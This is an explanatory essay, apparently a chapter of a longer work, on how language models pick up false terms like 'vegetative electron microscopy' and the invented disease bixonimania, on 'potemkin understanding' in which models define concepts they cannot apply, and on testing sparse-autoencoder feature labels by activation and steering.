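Some errors begin as accidents. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless term that sounds like a laboratory method. It came from a scanning error and has since appeared in dozens of research papers and in AI answers, according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology call such remnants "digital fossils" because they become embedded in models' training data.

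Models plausibly learned this error from their training data, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that the phrase appeared in the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and that its presence in freely available training data "could explain" this. The phrase is the same wherever it occurs, and probably little text contradicted it until people noticed the error. Both properties helped false rules survive in Krestnikov's maths experiments.

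In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by too much blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been through peer review) about it. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had also treated it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

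The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is entirely made up. Human researchers cited them anyway. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström suggests that a mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the chatbots more likely to present the condition as real. She also says that ChatGPT and similar systems, given only the symptoms, first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They mentioned bixonimania after ruling these out and being told about long hours at a screen.

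It is unclear whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or found it by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many companies use for training, but she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information. The answers of April 2024 came only a few months after the first posts. Since a large pretraining run can take months, at least some of those answers seem more likely to have come from live search. Testing the same models without web access could have helped to settle the question.

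The preprint server has since removed both papers. A chatbot can no longer find them there, but their removal wouldn't change a model that had already trained on them.

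## A model that can define a rhyme scheme and fails to use it

In the capital-city game, some models named the right capital in a direct test but still answered questions about it badly. False training text caused that gap, but a similar one appears in ordinary chatbots. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in the scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, although it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme when they asked about the result.

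The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, that is enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so one good question reveals it.

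To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f*. It takes any relevant text *x*, such as a poem or a proposed definition, and returns 1 if the text is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and 𝓕ₕ is the set of all the interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of texts for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

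Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways: they expect a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or they accept any poem with three lines. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem, so any person who rejects it understands haiku. This makes the poem a keystone. A model might also reject that poem, yet accept any poem about trains as a haiku. Since no person makes that mistake, no examiner would think of testing for it.

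A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every text in a keystone right but still misinterprets the concept. Exams written for people are therefore a valid test of models only if models' misunderstandings are ones that people also have.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students, too, often pass exams by memorising definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people a comparable test, but argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. Their results are therefore better evidence that a model can define a concept and still misuse it than that models differ from people in this respect.

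### Define, sort, produce, edit

The study used a correct definition as its basic test of whether a model understood a concept. It covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as analogy, nine ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. It tested seven models on three ways of using each concept.

- **Sorting.** The model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
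- **Producing.** The model writes an instance under extra constraints. For a literary technique, the instance might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The error rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

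| Model | Sorting, as published | Sorting, plain errors | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27.0% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33.0% | 62% | 52% |
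| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published sorting figures look worse than the plain ones because the researchers scaled them against chance. Someone who tosses a coin gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, and they wanted that to count as a rate of 1:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = \frac{\text{error rate}}{0.5}$$

The overall rate of 0.55 therefore means 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The figures for producing and editing need no conversion, because random text would hardly ever be a valid haiku. The LessWrong post halves those figures too, which makes the models look better than they were. Gemini's published rate for producing examples in game theory is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so every one of its examples must have failed.

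### Slips, sounds and generous marking

A person can understand a concept and still make mistakes when using it, and the producing task gave many opportunities for mistakes. For example, an outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To show that it understood this, a model had to fill in a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with a prescribed number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in some cases without repeating a number, which might take even an economist several attempts.

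Averaging the plain error rates of the seven models within each domain suggests that this difficulty mattered.

| Domain | Sorting | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models sorted examples best in game theory, but it was also by far their worst domain for producing them. Having to build a table to specification was probably a large part of the problem. The pattern reversed for the biases, where the models usually wrote acceptable examples but disagreed with the psychologists on about a third of the Reddit posts. Each label was the majority view of three psychologists reading one short post, so some of the disagreement may concern borderline cases. The figures for producing examples come from one response per model and concept, or at most 12 responses per model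 in each domain.

The same table is evidence against a second objection, that models fail because tokens hide spelling and sound. Sound plays no part in game theory, where GPT-4o failed to produce a valid example for 78% of the concepts it had defined, and it is essential to only four of the 12 literary techniques (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest). Tokens could still explain the ABAB failure without any misunderstanding of the scheme, because a model receives "rain" and "pane" as tokens and has to learn from text that they rhyme.

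The researchers marked the definitions themselves, so they might also have passed them too easily. They did require details, such as both the rhyme scheme and the metre of a Shakespearean sonnet. But a model can recite every detail without knowing which ones matter. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that researchers had falsified. Every model missed the same 69, and 62 of these lacked a necessary part. One definition of a standby component no longer mentioned that the failure had to be in the *primary* component. Sometimes a model noted a possible problem with a definition in its reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

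Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a single definition may be too weak a test of whether a model has a concept. They also tried requiring several correct sorting answers, but this improved the predictions only modestly. Their standard was strict, though, because a model then had to get ten more questions right. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases.

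### Disagreeing with one's own examples

The researchers also asked whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or several conflicting ones. Nine models wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged its own examples. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The average was 11%. (The published scores are again twice as high.)

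Mancoridis and colleagues take this as evidence of conflicting ideas, but it could also come from slips, like a bad rhyme that a poet notices when she rereads a draft. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fit this explanation, since both models reason before answering and so have a chance to correct a draft. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with itself in only 4.5% of cases without such reasoning.

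Asking a model to check its work doesn't reliably separate slips from misunderstandings. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked through problems in worlds with invented laws, such as force being mass times velocity, and then assessed their own work. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error, the models claimed they had made none.

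A more general version of the self-judgment test starts from an MMLU question that the model answers correctly. The model writes five related questions, answers them and grades its answers. It also grades versions of those answers to which it has deliberately added a subtle error. A grade counts as wrong if it rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one, and 31% of the grades were wrong. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not accept its own answer.

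The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that makes the same mistake twice goes undetected. The bound is not fully secure, because a model may fail to introduce a real error when told to, and a grader that then accepts the answer is correct.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original test on models from 2026. The closest study is *PotARCin* (2026), which uses visual puzzles. A model has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. It states the rule as a computer program, so researchers can run the definition instead of marking it by eye. They then compare the program with the model's answers when it sorts cases, produces them or works backwards from a result.

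When the program was correct but the other answer was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1% of cases on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another, so the five models were not applying a wrong rule consistently. But these percentages don't show how often such contradictions occur, because a correct program and a wrong answer will usually disagree anyway.

Other tests are more encouraging. When researchers reworded software testing exam questions that GPT-5 had already answered correctly, it still got 93.6% of them right (*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, 2026). However, recognising a question in new words is easier than using the idea in a new task.

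*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) comes closer to testing use by comparing what models say about mutations that make a drug ineffective with whether they endorse the drug. GPT-5 stated the resistance in 74.5% of 302 cases. It endorsed the drug in 8.0% of those cases, in 31.0% of the cases where it said it didn't know, and in 85.7% of the 35 cases where it denied any resistance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini endorsed the drug more often when they had stated the resistance than when they said they didn't know. Newer models may therefore connect what they can state with what they decide more reliably, though resistance to a drug is a single fact and not a general concept like Pareto optimality.

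### Finding a feature inside the network

Researchers can look for a model's representation of a concept in its activations instead of judging the model by its answers. Most neurons, the single units of a network, are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Networks represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites the model's activations *x* as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it in two steps:

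$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step computes a list *z* with the strength of every feature, where σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The second step uses these strengths to reconstruct the activations as *x̂*. Each row of *W*_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

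$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features, so the autoencoder has to describe each token with as few features as it can. Unlike the truth probes, which were trained on statements labelled true or false, it learns without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Because there are so many features, another language model usually labels them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the method to a 2023 OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short description of what they had in common, such as "references to the 1980s". To test the description, a model used it to predict how active the neuron would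 be at each token of other text. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Researchers have since applied the same method to sparse autoencoders. Feldhus and Kopf list several remaining faults. Labels tend to be too broad, and they change with the prompt, the model that writes them, and the collection of text that researchers search for strong activations. A low score can come from a poor label, a neuron that responds to several things, or a weak guessing model, while a high score may only show that the guessing model is good at finding patterns.

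### One feature, two tests

A feature's label can describe what activates the feature or what effects it has. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is most active in sentences about competition in business and finance. "Business competition" would be a reasonable label based on those sentences.

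An input-based test checks whether the label predicts what activates the feature. A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. For a label about business, suppose the highest activations in the five business sentences are 6, 8, 0, 7 and 4, and those in five sentences about gardening are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The averages are 5 and 0.2. The label passes because the first average is higher, and it would also pass with a much smaller difference.

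An output-based test checks whether changing the feature affects the model's writing as the label predicts. Researchers fix the strength of feature *f* at a high value α while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think". In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, they add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the new activations are

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

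where *z_f* is the feature's original strength and *w_f* its direction. Raising a feature from 2 to 100 adds 98 times its direction and leaves everything else as it was.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues collect 12 such continuations, and 12 for each of two other random features. A judge model then has to choose the set that fits the label. This resembles plug-in evaluation, which tested Gemma's explanations of invented words by their effect on its answers.

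When the researchers amplified the business feature, the model wrote about war. A judge looking for "business competition" would have little reason to choose those texts, so that label passes the first test and probably fails the second. The label "war" should fail the first test and pass the second, since a sentence about Napoleon isn't the sort of text that activates the feature. The feature responds to business text but produces text about war because it promotes the word "war" where people write about trade wars and bidding wars.

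For one group of features in the small model Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose the right set 49.2% of the time when the labels came from activating passages, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't tell, it recognised the right set in only about (49.2 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) = 24% of cases. It chose the right set 56.5% of the time when the labels were based on the words a feature promotes. Labels that used both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

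The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the label based on outputs was more general, and for another 23, each label described a different aspect of the feature. For the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear connection.

A feature's effect on outputs can also help researchers find the inputs that activate it. Some features appear to be dead because nothing in the researchers' text collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the words these features promote to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the network and 9% in another.

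### Labels that fail when researchers change the feature

How well a feature detects a concept in text is a poor guide to how well it steers what the model writes. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched given concepts. Several found features that almost perfectly separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but very few of these features reliably steered the model's writing.

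*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that the effect of changing a feature can depend heavily on the size of the change. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model stressed that it is only an AI. Without any intervention, these disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity. If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should have produced at least as many disclaimers.

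Adding the feature's direction multiplied by 500, about a third of the average size of the activations, instead replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000 times, the disclaimers were gone. Only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent, so some of the change came from damage to the model. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2 2B, where weakening a similar feature made the model drop the disclaimer and write coherently as "we".

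It is unclear how common such switches are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no others that kept the output coherent. The usual automatic checks also missed some breakdowns, detecting no damage in cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic. They matched features to the tags that users of the Stack Exchange forums give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features that seemed likely to influence the output. On AxBench, a benchmark where sparse autoencoders had previously done badly, steering Gemma 2 with these features worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. A plain instruction in the prompt still worked better. Because the method keeps only the 50 best matches, the result shows that some labels describe real effects, but not that a typical label does.

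A label that passes a test may still hold only for the prompts in that test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of steering varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

### What an accurate label leaves open

A feature labeled "rhyme schemes" might be active whenever a text discusses rhyme schemes, and strengthening it might make the model discuss them. The label would pass both tests, but the model could still write a poem that doesn't rhyme, because discussing rhyme schemes and choosing a rhyming word are different tasks.

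A label can also be accurate when the idea it describes is false. A model trained on the false baking documents might have a feature that someone correctly labels "cakes baked at 450°F", even though that is the wrong temperature for baking cakes.

The two tests also don't show that the model normally relies on a feature. Strengthening a feature shows what it can do at levels that normal text may never produce. Suppressing it to see whether an ability disappears is more informative, but a negative result can still mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, including the one for disclaimers, and asked for a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one feature left the answers intact. When all three were suppressed, some replies stayed grammatical but had placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. This happened in 7 of 72 replies,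 compared with 6 of 2,400 when random changes disturbed the activations by the same amount. The three features could evidently stand in for one another, so a model that copes without a feature may still have been using it.
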